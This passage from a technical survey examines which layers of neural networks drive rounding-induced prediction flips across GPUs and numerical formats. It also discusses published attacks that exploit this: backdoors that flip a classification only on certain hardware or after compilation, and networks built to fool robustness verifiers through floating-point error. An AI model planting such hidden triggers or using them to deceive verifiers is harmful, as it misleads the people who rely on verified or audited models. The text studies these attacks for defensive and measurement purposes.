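When $i = 0$, the whole network runs on B, so it predicts class $b$ and $\delta(0)$ is negative. When $i = L$, the number of layers, it all runs on A and $\delta(L)$ is positive. Increasing $i$ from 0 to $L$ moves the network from B to A one layer at a time.

The runs for $i-1$ and $i$ are identical up to layer $i-1$, and both finish on B. They differ only in the device that computes layer $i$. Let $z$ be the activation that enters this layer, $A_i(z)$ and $B_i(z)$ the two devices' results, and $G$ the rest of the computation on B up to the logit difference. Then

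$$\delta(i) - \delta(i-1) = G(A_i(z)) - G(B_i(z)) \approx \nabla G \cdot \big(A_i(z) - B_i(z)\big) = u_i \cdot e_i.$$

Each step of the sweep therefore measures the layer's local deviation, weighted by its influence on the decision. The steps also form a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \big(\delta(i) - \delta(i-1)\big) = \delta(L) - \delta(0).$$

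This holds exactly, even where the gradient is a poor approximation. Here is an example with four layers.

| $i$ | Layers on A | Layers on B | $\delta(i)$ | Effect of layer $i$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1–4 | −0.004 | | $b$ |
| 1 | 1 | 2–4 | −0.003 | +0.001 | $b$ |
| 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | +0.001 | +0.004 | $a$ |
| 3 | 1–3 | 4 | −0.001 | −0.002 | $b$ |
| 4 | 1–4 | none | +0.002 | +0.003 | $a$ |

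The effects add up to 0.006, the change from −0.004 to +0.002. Layer 2 contributes most, and layer 3 works against the flip.

To summarise many backdoored models, Möller and colleagues added up absolute values over the target images $x$:

$$\Delta(i) = \sum_x \big|\delta_x(i) - \delta_x(i-1)\big|.$$

The absolute values in the example add up to 0.010, not 0.006, and layer 3 makes up a fifth of the total although it opposed the flip. Two layers that contributed +0.01 and −0.01 in every model would top the ranking even though their effects cancel out. The aggregate shows which layers move the logit difference, but not which of them caused the flip. Dividing each signed effect by $\delta(L) - \delta(0)$ before averaging would show that, and in the example it gives shares of 17%, 67%, −33% and 50%.

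### Traces from three image classifiers

In the vision transformer, the first layer accounted for most of the change in the logit difference. This layer converts each 32 by 32 block of pixels into a vector, and it is the model's only convolution. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, which consist mainly of convolutions, the flip built up over many layers, and no single layer caused it. Their traces resemble a random walk that sometimes crosses zero.

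The pattern also depends on the devices. Möller and colleagues report no measurable difference in the vision transformer's convolution between the H100 and either the A100 or the A40. But the first layer dominates in their example trace, which is labelled as A100 to H100. The convolution therefore seems to matter for some device pairs, but it is unclear from the paper which ones.

PyTorch's default use of TF32 for convolutions may explain part of this. The Quadro RTX 6000, the oldest GPU in the study, doesn't support TF32, so if the defaults were active, the convolution would run at lower precision on the newer GPUs. That would produce an unusually large deviation in pairs that include the RTX 6000, but it wouldn't explain a jump between an A100 and an H100.

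Evidence from elsewhere is limited. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that early convolutions can start the drift between backends in image classifiers, but it probed only selected layers.

Möller and colleagues also distinguished the layer where a deviation arises from the layer that an attacker changes. Once the chosen image is at a near-tie, their backdoor attack tries 256 variants of the model per round, half with reordered weights and half with five flipped bits, until two devices classify it differently. They repeated the attack on the vision transformer, changing only the first convolution, where only bit flips are possible. It succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 96% for the full attack and 94% for bit flips without this restriction.

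The attack can work even if the convolution doesn't differ between the devices. A changed weight in the first layer shifts the activations that every later layer receives, which changes the rounding errors in those layers. A defender who traces the deviation to an attention layer may therefore find nothing wrong with that layer's weights.

### When the effects don't add up

The sweep measures the effect of layer $i$ with A's activations coming in and B's arithmetic afterwards. Running B first and A second reverses both conditions. If the layers' effects add, the two sweeps agree except for the sign. But suppose a network has two layers, and $\delta$ is +0.002 when both run on A and −0.004 otherwise. Starting with everything on B, moving layer 1 to A changes nothing, so layer 2 accounts for the whole change. Starting with everything on A, moving layer 1 to B produces the whole change, so layer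 1 accounts for it. Running the sweep in both directions would reveal such a case.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry for ordinary patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If an output needs both of two components, restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, but damaging either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and damaging only one leaves it intact.

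Labels can show this asymmetry even when the effects add perfectly. In the four-layer example, with everything on B, moving layer 2 to A helps class $a$ the most but only produces an exact tie, so no single layer is sufficient to give class $a$ the lead. With everything on A, moving either layer 2 or layer 4 to B flips the label, so both are necessary.

To measure how far the effects of individual layers are from adding up, Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward blocks in windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL. The peak joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Those patches replaced information about the subject of a sentence, which is a much bigger change than a rounding difference, so a linear approximation should work better for rounding differences.

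At the scale of rounding, though, a tiny change in a later layer's input can also alter how that layer rounds its own results. The step from $\delta(i-1)$ to $\delta(i)$ then includes the change in these later rounding errors as well as $u_i \cdot e_i$. Islam and colleagues found that a model's output responds to such small changes with plateaus and sudden jumps, so the extra term could be as large as $u_i \cdot e_i$ itself. Finishing both runs in 64-bit arithmetic would nearly remove the extra term, but the runs would no longer reproduce the original flip exactly.

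Patching can also fail to single out any layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching individual layers of LLaMA-2 13B had almost no average effect at any depth. In the smaller StableLM-2 1.6B, patching almost any layer, even the earliest, restored the correct answer completely. Either result could mean that the processing is spread over many layers or that the method missed a specific site. A cross-hardware sweep is better constrained because its effects must add up to a known total, but that total may still consist of many small contributions.

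### Which output to measure

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities. Each part of a transformer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so its influence on the logits is roughly additive. But its effect on a probability depends on the starting value, and they note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John gave a book to", where the earlier text makes "Mary" the right answer. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of 3%, so a patch could lower it by at most 3 points on average. Using probability, they missed one of two attention heads known to work against the correct answer, but they found both when they used the logit difference.

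This matters less at a near-tie. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, the probability of class $a$ is $1/(1 + e^{-\delta})$, which changes by about a quarter of the change in $\delta$ when $\delta$ is close to zero. In the example, the effect of 0.006 on $\delta$ changes the probability by 0.0015, and both measures rank the layers in the same order.

Recording only the predicted label gives much less information. In the example, the label changes at layers 2, 3 and 4. If the sweep had started at −0.0055 instead of −0.004, the same four effects would have produced −0.0045, −0.0005, −0.0025 and +0.0005. The label would have changed only at layer 4, although layer 2 still contributed more.

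The logit difference compares only two chosen classes, so it would miss a third class that takes the lead partway through the sweep. It can also improve when a patch damages the model in general, because damage tends to lower the logit of the leading class. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

### Chance and selection

Patching every layer and reporting the best one will produce a best layer even in random data. *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems that a model normally solves but gets wrong after misleading text, such as worked examples with false answers or a distracting puzzle. Tai replaced one layer's activations at the first generated token with those from a clean prompt, and counted how often the right answer returned. With 19 problems and 15 layers, chance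 alone would produce a gap of at least 32 points between the best and worst layers in about one test in twenty.

To guard against this, Tai repeatedly split the problems in half, using one half to select every layer with a recovery rate of at least 30% and the other to compare those layers with the rest.

| Model and misleading text | Advantage of the selected layers on new problems | Splits in which both halves had the same best layer |
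|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, false examples | 45.1 points | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 32.6 points | 33% |
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 17.7 points | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false examples | 5.5 points (95% interval −9.2 to 20.0) | 52% |

In the first three cases, the result for a group of layers replicated on new problems, but the single best layer varied. Checking results on new problems would also suit cross-hardware traces. The vision transformer's first convolution would probably pass this test for device pairs where its effect is large, but a ranking of the many small contributions in ResNet-18 might not.

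Tai also replaced the clean activations with random numbers of similar size. For Llama3-8B with false examples, clean activations restored the answer in 63% of cases and random ones in 23%, so the content of the patch mattered. With the puzzle, random activations did at least as well, at 47% compared with 38%, so the patch may work there by disrupting the misled computation. The equivalent control for a comparison between two GPUs replaces a layer's deviation with random vectors of the same length. If these flip the label about as often, the near-tie explains the flip better than anything specific to that layer.

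The hardware traces have their own selection effect. Every trace starts below zero and ends above it, because the analysis includes only models on which the devices disagree. Even if each layer's effect were pure chance, the average layer would appear to push towards the flip. The attack adds to this effect by searching hundreds of variants for one whose rounding errors happen to line up. The traces therefore describe deliberately constructed flips, and accidental flips may arise in different layers. Studying accidental flips requires ordinary models and inputs on which devices disagree by chance. These are very rare among pictures but much easier to find in the output of a language model.

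## Which parts of a transformer contribute most to a flip?

Researchers have variously attributed numerical error in transformers to the feed-forward blocks, to the points where a GPU stores its results in memory, and to the last few layers, or have found that no particular depth is responsible. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

A toy network has three layers. Each layer doubles the incoming difference between two runs and adds a new difference of 1, so $J_i = 2$ and $e_i = 1$ for every layer in the recursion $d_i = J_i d_{i-1} + e_i$.

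| Layer | New difference | Accumulated difference | Share of the final difference that began here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 of 7 |

Each layer introduces the same amount of error, and the accumulated error is largest after the last layer, yet more than half of the final difference began in the first layer. These measurements don't show the effect on the decision, which depends on how much of the final difference lies in the direction that separates the top two tokens and on how large the gap between their scores is. The effect on benchmark accuracy is even less direct, because a changed token often leaves the final answer the same.

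### Patching between eager and compiled execution

PyTorch can run a model eagerly, one operation at a time, or compile it first, which merges and reorders the operations. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, a paper on backdoors that stay inactive until someone compiles the model, compares the two modes with a layer-by-layer patching test. Feed-forward blocks accounted for roughly 70 to 80% of the difference in the final logits. Attention contributed less, although its contribution was larger in deeper layers, and embeddings and normalisation had very little influence.

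The paper reports this result in one paragraph, without a figure or table, and tested only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It also does not make clear exactly what the patches replaced. Suppose attention introduces a difference of 0.001 into the residual stream, and the feed-forward block outputs exactly twice its input in both modes. The block then adds another 0.002, for a total of 0.003. Copying the block's output from the other run removes two thirds of that difference, even though the block introduced no rounding error. Running both versions of the block on the same input would avoid this problem.

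The percentage may also be a share of absolute effects, which, as with the hardware traces, needn't match the share of the net change.

It would not be surprising if feed-forward blocks contributed a large share, because they do most of the computation. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, they hold two thirds of each layer's weights. Compilation may widen the gap between feed-forward blocks and attention. A compiler can merge the chain of simple entry-by-entry operations in a feed-forward block so that the GPU no longer rounds the results in between. Attention often runs as a single ready-made kernel with or without compilation, which leaves the compiler less to change.

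### Error compared with an FP32 run

Zhu and colleagues, who developed HEAL, carried out the most detailed study of where rounding error in language models comes from. They tested five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They compared low-precision runs of each model with an FP32 reference run on an H100. They fed the reference run's tokens to every low-precision run, so all the runs processed the same text even where they would have chosen different tokens.

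They divide the error after each attention step into three parts. Let $F$ be the exact step, $\hat F$ its low-precision version, $h$ the residual stream and $C$ the cache of results from earlier tokens, with hats on values that already contain rounding errors. Then

$$\hat F(\hat h,\hat C) - F(h,C) = \underbrace{\hat F(\hat h,\hat C) - F(\hat h,\hat C)}_{\text{newly made}} + \underbrace{F(\hat h,\hat C) - F(\hat h,C)}_{\text{from earlier tokens}} + \underbrace{F(\hat h,C) - F(h,C)}_{\text{from earlier layers}}.$$

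The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact. A feed-forward block has no middle part, since it processes each token separately.

Zhu and colleagues did not use patching to measure these parts. They recorded squared errors for many tokens and fitted a straight line for each block. For a feed-forward block, the line is

$$J \approx \lambda E + \beta,$$

where $E$ is the squared error in the residual stream that enters the block and $J$ is the squared error in what the block adds to the stream. The slope $\lambda$ describes how the block passes on inherited error. The intercept $\beta$ estimates the error it would make even with a perfect input. To limit the influence of extreme values, they took the median of the slopes between pairs of data points. For attention, they fitted a second slope for errors in the cache.

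They then worked backwards from the end of the model. Suppose the last feed-forward block's $\beta$ is 20% of the total squared error at that point. Then 20% of the error is attributed to that block, and the other 80% to earlier steps. If new errors in attention make up 10% of the error one step earlier and new errors in the cache make up 5%, attention is assigned 8% of the total (10% of the remaining 80%) and the cache 4%, which leaves 68% for the layers before. This method therefore attributes an early error to the layer where it began, even if later layers amplify it.

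In BF16, the squared error in the residual stream grew exponentially with depth. Part of that growth may occur because the stream's values usually get larger as each block adds to them, so the relative error may grow more slowly. The earliest layers contributed little.

The method adds up the squares of errors from different sources, so it has to assume that the errors are unrelated. It also counts error in every direction, including directions that don't affect the choice of token. One of the study's own tests suggests that its ranking of layers is rough. To save time, Zhu and colleagues looked for layers where attention could run without the extra precision. They tried omitting it from the layers with the smallest estimated contributions, and then from the first layers in the model. Omitting it from the first layers worked better for all five models, and in Qwen3-14B they could do so for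 14 of the 40 layers.

### Rounding when results go into memory

16-bit inference does most of its arithmetic at higher precision. Zhu and colleagues inspected the machine instructions of the main kernels on an A100 and found that these kernels mostly add in FP32. The GPU rounds to 16 bits when a kernel finishes and stores its result for the next one.

To separate the two sources of error, they ran each operation in three ways on the same recorded inputs: entirely in FP32, in ordinary BF16, and in FP32 with only the inputs and outputs rounded to BF16. Let $E$ be the mean squared error of ordinary BF16 and $T$ that of the version with rounded inputs and outputs, both compared with FP32, and let $L$ be the mean squared difference between those two versions. Their estimate of the share caused by the arithmetic is

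$$\frac12\left(\frac{E-T}{E} + \frac{L}{E}\right).$$

This share was negligible for every kind of operation except attention, where the kernel also rounds some intermediate results and, in the software used, falls back on the less precise TF32 format.

Two GPUs that round the same number to BF16 get the same result, so rounding can make machines differ only if something else differs first, such as the order in which they add numbers. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that differences between machines are strictly a problem of rounding between kernels.

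Storing results in BF16 removes most tiny differences between them but makes a few much larger. Suppose two GPUs compute the same sum in FP32 and get results that differ by $d = 2^{-22}$, or about 0.00000024. Near 1, BF16 numbers are $s = 2^{-7}$, or about 0.0078, apart. Usually both results round to the same BF16 number and the difference disappears. But if a rounding threshold lies between them, the difference grows to a full step $s$. If the results are equally likely to fall anywhere between two BF16 numbers, this happens with probability $d/s$, or once in 32,768 cases. The average difference stays the same, at $(d/s)\cdot s = d$, but the average squared difference rises from $d^2$ to $(d/s)\cdot s^2 = ds$, which is 32,768 times as large.

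A BF16 run's distance from the FP32 reference is also a different measure from the disagreement between two GPUs. Zhu and colleagues found that BF16 runs on different GPUs were about equally far from the reference. Two of these runs could still be almost identical to each other, because they share most of their rounding errors.

### Removing one source at a time

HEAL provides more direct evidence than the fitted lines, because Zhu and colleagues added its parts one by one. They first kept the residual stream and the output of every operation in FP32, while the matrix multiplications still took FP16 inputs. Next they stored the vectors that attention compares and mixes as 16-bit integers with a shared scale. A 16-bit floating-point number uses several bits for its exponent, which is wasteful when the values in a vector are of similar size. With the shared scale, if the largest value is $M$,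 neighbouring numbers are $M/32{,}767$ apart.

The last part makes the inputs to matrix multiplications more precise. HEAL splits each input $h$ into two FP16 numbers:

$$h \approx h_{\text{hi}} + \frac{h_{\text{lo}}}{2^{10}}.$$

For 1.00012, which FP16 alone would round to 1, the two numbers are 1 and about 0.123. The GPU uses its fast 16-bit circuits to multiply each by the weights, then adds the results.

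They evaluated the variants on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions and counted an answer as changed if it differed from the FP32 reference's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The error is the mean squared error of the final vector before the unembedding.

| Arithmetic | Squared error | Changed answers | Time per token on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.03% | 41.7 ms |
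| FP16 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.84% | – |
| TF32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.11% | 114.8 ms |
| FP32 residual stream and outputs | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.36% | 47.5 ms |
| Same, with more precise attention | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.92% | 53.7 ms |
| Complete HEAL | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07% | 91.7 ms |
| FP32 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 546.5 ms |

Keeping the residual stream and outputs in FP32 removed 73% of the squared error seen with ordinary FP16 in this model, and between 72% and 86% across the five models. This step also rescaled the weights, which may account for a little of the improvement. Attention and feed-forward blocks both write to the residual stream, so the largest source of error can't be attributed to either alone.

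With the residual stream in FP32, most of the remaining error came from attention and the KV cache. Once these were more precise, the matrix multiplications and feed-forward blocks made up a larger share of the remaining error. A ranking of components by error is therefore valid only for one combination of number formats.

Complete HEAL takes 70 to 120% more time per token than BF16 but is much faster than full FP32. It makes the errors small enough that they rarely change an answer, but it doesn't make runs bitwise identical.

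### Is there a threshold for flips?

Zhu and colleagues describe a threshold below which numerical error is harmless and above which many answers start to flip. They tested 200 medical questions at 24 levels of precision. For 20 of these, they ran the model in FP32 but cut every stored result to between 3 and 22 fraction bits. They report that even 1% of BF16's squared error is above the threshold, so protecting only the one or two worst layers wouldn't bring the error below it.

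Their larger test looks more like a gradual decline. Between BF16 and complete HEAL, the squared error in Qwen3-14B falls by a factor of 100,000, so the typical error, its square root, falls by a factor of about 320. Answers change 115 times less often. Near-ties would produce roughly this pattern without any threshold. If very small gaps are about equally common at every size, the number an error can close is proportional to the error's size. On a logarithmic error scale, this relationship seems flat at first and then seems to shoot up.

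The average error can also rise without many more flips. When Zhu and colleagues left out the extra precision for attention in Qwen3-14B's first 14 layers, the mean squared error on the benchmark rose almost fourfold, but the share of changed answers rose only from 0.92% to 1.01%. They had chosen the layers by median error, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

Many of the flips that remained at high precision were on questions where the model switched between several options or never reached a conclusion. An answer can also change at any of the hundreds of tokens that lead up to it. The flip rate therefore depends on the questions and the length of the answers as well as on the arithmetic.

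### Error that stays flat with depth

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) found that numerical differences between GPUs stayed about the same from the beginning of each model to the end, apart from spikes at individual operations. They measured how much results vary between GPUs that run the same model correctly, so that a customer could check whether a remote provider had run the promised model. They ran the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B and the image classifier ResNet-152 on four types of GPU, using FP32 with TF32 turned off, and compared the output of every operation between pairs of GPUs. The average difference was typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$.

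It isn't clear whether these errors are local or accumulated. The formula compares complete runs on the same input, in which each operation would receive slightly different values on each GPU. But Yao and colleagues also use the numbers as tolerances for single operations that start from agreed inputs. If the errors are local, they don't conflict with Zhu and colleagues' findings, since each layer of the toy network also adds the same error while the total grows.

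If the reported errors are accumulated errors, the two studies disagree about how error grows, but they measured it under different conditions. Zhu and colleagues used BF16 and measured only the residual stream, whereas Yao and colleagues used FP32 and included all kinds of operations, many of which rescale their output. The studies agree on the overall size of the error. For Qwen3-8B in FP32, Zhu and colleagues report a final squared error of $1.9 \cdot 10^{-10}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about $1.4 \cdot 10^{-5}$, close to the upper end of the range that Yao and colleagues report.

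### Worst-case bounds

Theory can guarantee a limit on rounding error, but the limit is usually far above the errors that occur. For a sum $s$ of $n$ numbers $x_i$, the computed result $\hat s$ satisfies

$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku},$$

where $u$ is half the step just above 1. With 4,096 additions in FP32, $\gamma$ is about 0.00024. If the individual rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, they partly cancel, and a limit of about $4u\sqrt{k}$, or 0.000015, holds with at least 99.93% confidence. Even this limit is loose when positive and negative terms cancel, because $\sum_i |x_i|$ can be much larger than the sum itself.

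Yao and colleagues calculated theoretical bounds for each operation. In the two language models, the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the differences they measured between GPUs. For ResNet-152, the bounds and measurements were mostly similar in size.

Chaining the bounds through a whole network makes them much looser. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, note that worst-case bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth, so they concentrate on one step at a time. Suppose a program first computes a number $y$ and then applies a function $f$. To first order, any relative error in $y$ reaches the result multiplied by

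$$\left|\frac{y f'(y)}{f(y)}\right|.$$

Attention uses the exponential function to turn scores into weights, and this function multiplies a small relative error in a score $y$ by about $|y|$. A rounding error of 0.4% in a score of 20 therefore changes its exponential by about 8%.

Budzinskiy and colleagues used this to choose which calculations to run at higher precision. In GPT-2 XL, they simulated low-precision addition for the sums that produce attention scores, keeping only 7 fraction bits. They then recomputed in FP32 the 0.9% of sums whose errors the next step would magnify most. This brought the model's output probabilities as close to those of a full FP32 run as keeping 10 bits in every sum did. Recomputing the same number of sums had no effect when they were chosen at random or because they were the most prone to rounding error themselves.

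### A theory of layer-by-layer fragility

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, combines local error and amplification in one bound for the whole model. Let $X_L$ be the exact output of the last of $L$ layers, $\tilde X_L$ the computed output and $\epsilon$ the precision of the number format. Then, to first order,

$$\|\tilde X_L - X_L\| \le \epsilon\,(M_1 A_1 + M_2 A_2 + \dots + M_L A_L), \qquad A_\ell = (1+\rho_{\ell+1})(1+\rho_{\ell+2})\cdots(1+\rho_L).$$

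$M_\ell$ bounds the new error introduced in layer $\ell$, combining contributions from attention, normalisation and everything else. $A_\ell$ bounds how much the later layers can amplify that error, and is 1 for the last layer. The number $\rho_k$ is the largest factor by which the update in layer $k$ can stretch a small difference. The 1 in each bracket comes from the residual connection, which passes the difference on unchanged.

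With 40 layers and $\rho_k = 0.1$ in every layer, the bound multiplies an error from the first layer by $1.1^{39}$, or about 41, and an error from the last layer by 1. With $\rho_k = 1$, the factor for the first layer is about 550 billion. Early layers therefore contribute more to the bound than later ones unless their local errors are much smaller. Zhu and colleagues found that early layers contribute little in practice. This doesn't contradict the bound, because real errors rarely point in the direction that every later layer stretches most.

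The proof ignores terms of order $\epsilon^2$ and assumes that a known constant bounds the error of each kernel. These constants depend on the hardware and software, and Baek doesn't derive them for each kernel. The quantities in the formula require too much computation to calculate exactly, so the tests used estimates.

Baek tested the estimates on GPT-2 in 18 runs, comparing BF16 and FP16 with FP32. The predicted total had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual error in the final output, which fell to 0.21 when Baek left out the amplification factors. Including them improved the prediction in 17 of the 18 runs, which supports that part of the theory, but a correlation of 0.37 explains only about 14% of the variation.

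Baek then tested the predicted ranking of individual layers with a patching experiment. For the inputs with the largest errors, Baek replaced one low-precision block at a time with its FP32 counterpart and measured how much the final error fell. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured importance was 0.36. The prediction identified the more important of two layers in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the predicted top three layers included half of the measured top three, compared with a quarter for three layers chosen at random from GPT-2's 12. Unlike the fitted lines that Zhu and colleagues used, this experiment checks predictions against actual interventions, but it covers only one small model from 2019.

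### Damage from a single flipped bit

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, studied hardware faults, such as those that cosmic radiation can cause. In each trial, they flipped one bit in one number while a model was running. The trials covered three models and 13 tasks. To compare layers, they kept the type of fault the same and moved it from one transformer block to the next. Accuracy was stable when the fault was in an early or middle block and lower when it was in one of the last three or four.

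Faults in late blocks lowered the score by only one or two percentage points more than faults in earlier blocks. On a set of science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20% without faults, between 81.26 and 82.21% with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16 and 80.39% with a fault in one of the last three. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of blocks that follow the fault, since later processing can partly correct it.

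Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the second matrix of the feed-forward block, which compresses a long vector back to the width of the residual stream. Faults there lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. The first matrix, which expands the vector, was the least sensitive. The effect of faults in the cache followed no simple pattern with depth. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9.

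We can infer little about rounding from these results, because flipping a bit can change a number far more than rounding does. Flipping the highest exponent bit of an FP16 number turns 0.5 into 32,768, whereas rounding to FP16 changes an ordinary-sized number by at most 0.05%. On the yes-or-no questions, flipping that bit reduced Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy to 62.79%, compared with at least 80.46% for any other bit. Rounding also differs from a bit flip in that it affects almost every number in the model at once.

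Number formats rank differently for flipped bits than for rounding. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered from flipped bits best in FP16, followed by FP32 and then BF16, but FP32 has by far the smallest rounding error of the three.

### Comparing the measurements

| What the study measured | Study | Runs compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error made locally | Zhu and colleagues | BF16 and FP32 | Uneven across layers, small in the earliest |
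| Error made locally or accumulated (unclear) | Yao and colleagues | Pairs of GPUs in FP32 | Flat with depth, with spikes |
| Error accumulated | Zhu and colleagues | BF16 and FP32 | Exponential growth with depth |
| Error accumulated | Baek | BF16 or FP16 and FP32 | Local error and amplification both matter |
| Effect on the logits | *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* | Eager and compiled | 70–80% from feed-forward blocks |
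| Effect on output probabilities | Budzinskiy and colleagues | Simulated low precision and FP32 | About 1% of attention sums matter most |
| Effect on final answers | Zhu and colleagues | Several formats and FP32 | Fewer changes as each source of error shrinks |
| Effect on accuracy | Huang and colleagues | With and without one flipped bit | Most damage in the last three or four blocks |

Damage from one large fault in the last blocks is compatible with rounding error that comes from most of the network, because one large fault and millions of tiny ones are different disturbances. One study attributes the error to feed-forward blocks and another to 16-bit storage. These findings are also compatible, because the first study divides the error by component and the second by type of operation, and feed-forward blocks store results too.

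The role of early layers is less settled. Zhu and colleagues found that they contribute little, while Islam and colleagues describe strong amplification there. Both can be true if early layers introduce only small rounding errors but enlarge differences already present in the input. Nobody has tested both effects on the same model. Results also vary among image models. The first layer of the vision transformer dominated for some pairs of GPUs, while ResNet-18 had no dominant layer.

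It is also unclear how much normalisation contributes. It had minimal influence in the test of eager and compiled execution, but it is one of the main terms in Baek's theory. Baek also tried to reduce errors during training by adjusting the normalisation in the layers that were risky according to the theory. Compared with adjusting randomly chosen layers, this reduced the largest error from 0.0085 to 0.0031 but the average final error by only 3%. Normalisation may therefore matter mainly in rare extreme cases. The models also differ, since GPT-2 uses an older form of normalisation than Llama and Qwen.

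It is also unclear whether attention or feed-forward blocks contribute more to flips. The 70 to 80% figure comes from small models and a change of compiler mode, which may affect feed-forward blocks more than a change of GPU would. The study by Zhu and colleagues covers larger models, but it measures the size of the error in the final vector instead of its effect on the gap between the top two tokens.

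## Do robustness proofs and checks on computed results survive rounding?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can flip a network's decision. Most of these proofs are about a function on real numbers, but the network runs as a floating-point program, which computes a slightly different function. So even when the proof is correct, a change below that size can still flip the program's decision.

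In the worked example with $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the point $x = (1.2, 0.4)$ is exactly 0.04 from the boundary, so a perfect verifier certifies every radius below 0.04. If a machine computes every gap 0.000001 too low, its boundary is 0.0000002 closer to $x$. A change of size 0.0399999 in the worst direction then flips the machine's decision, even though the verifier certified that radius.

Let $m$ be the smallest exact gap anywhere in the certified region, and let $e$ be the largest rounding error in the gap on the machine that runs the network. The computed gap is at least $m - e$, so the decision is safe if

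$$m > e.$$

A proof about real numbers establishes only that $m > 0$. In the example, a certified radius of 0.0399 would leave $m = 5 \times 0.0001 = 0.0005$, which is 500 times the rounding error. The verifier is usually a floating-point program too, so its estimate of $m$ may be slightly wrong.

### Certified pictures with misclassified neighbours

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an adversary can exploit floating-point error in verification. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, whose solver uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. They trained two small networks to resist attack, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The handwritten-digit network had a provable robustness of 94.63% at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network had 44.73%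 at 2/255.

In their argument, $m(x)$ is the smallest exact gap among all allowed changes to a picture $x$. If one gradually dims a certified picture, $m(x)$ changes continuously and usually reaches zero at some brightness. Just before that, $m(x)$ is positive but smaller than the rounding error. The verifier is correct to certify the picture there, but rounding can reverse the sign of the gap for at least one allowed change.

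Jia and Rinard dimmed 32 certified pictures from each data set almost to this point, then looked for a misclassified neighbour of each picture. They did this separately for five convolution routines in PyTorch. The table shows for how many of the 32 pictures they found a misclassified neighbour.

| Convolution routine | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
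| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 successes in 320 cases. Of those successes, 32 were with Winograd's method, which has the largest rounding error of the five. Many of the failures occurred because the solver ran out of time before locating the edge precisely, so they don't show that the other certificates were sound.

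These results matter when an adversary can choose the input. We can infer little from them about ordinary pictures, because the dimmed images have pixel values between the usual 256 levels, and a picture would hardly ever be this close to the edge of its verified region by chance.

CROWN, a less precise verifier, did better here. It tracks a region that is certain to contain every reachable activation, and it certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Because it overestimates this region, it can't certify a picture whose true $m$ is tiny, which gives it an accidental safety margin.

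That protection disappears if the adversary also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which the winning logit exceeds the other by $10^{-7}$ throughout the certified region. CROWN certified it, but rounding reversed the decision with all five routines. Requiring a minimum logit gap wouldn't detect such a network, because a final layer can multiply both logits by ten million and raise the gap to 1.

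Complete verifiers have the same weakness. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses rounding errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. For example, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart, so the 1 disappears and the result is 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1 again. Part of a network that depends on this sum could therefore be off in the verifier's calculation and on in actual use. A company that accepts networks from outside because of their verified scores could be misled in this way.

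### Certified radii that are slightly too large

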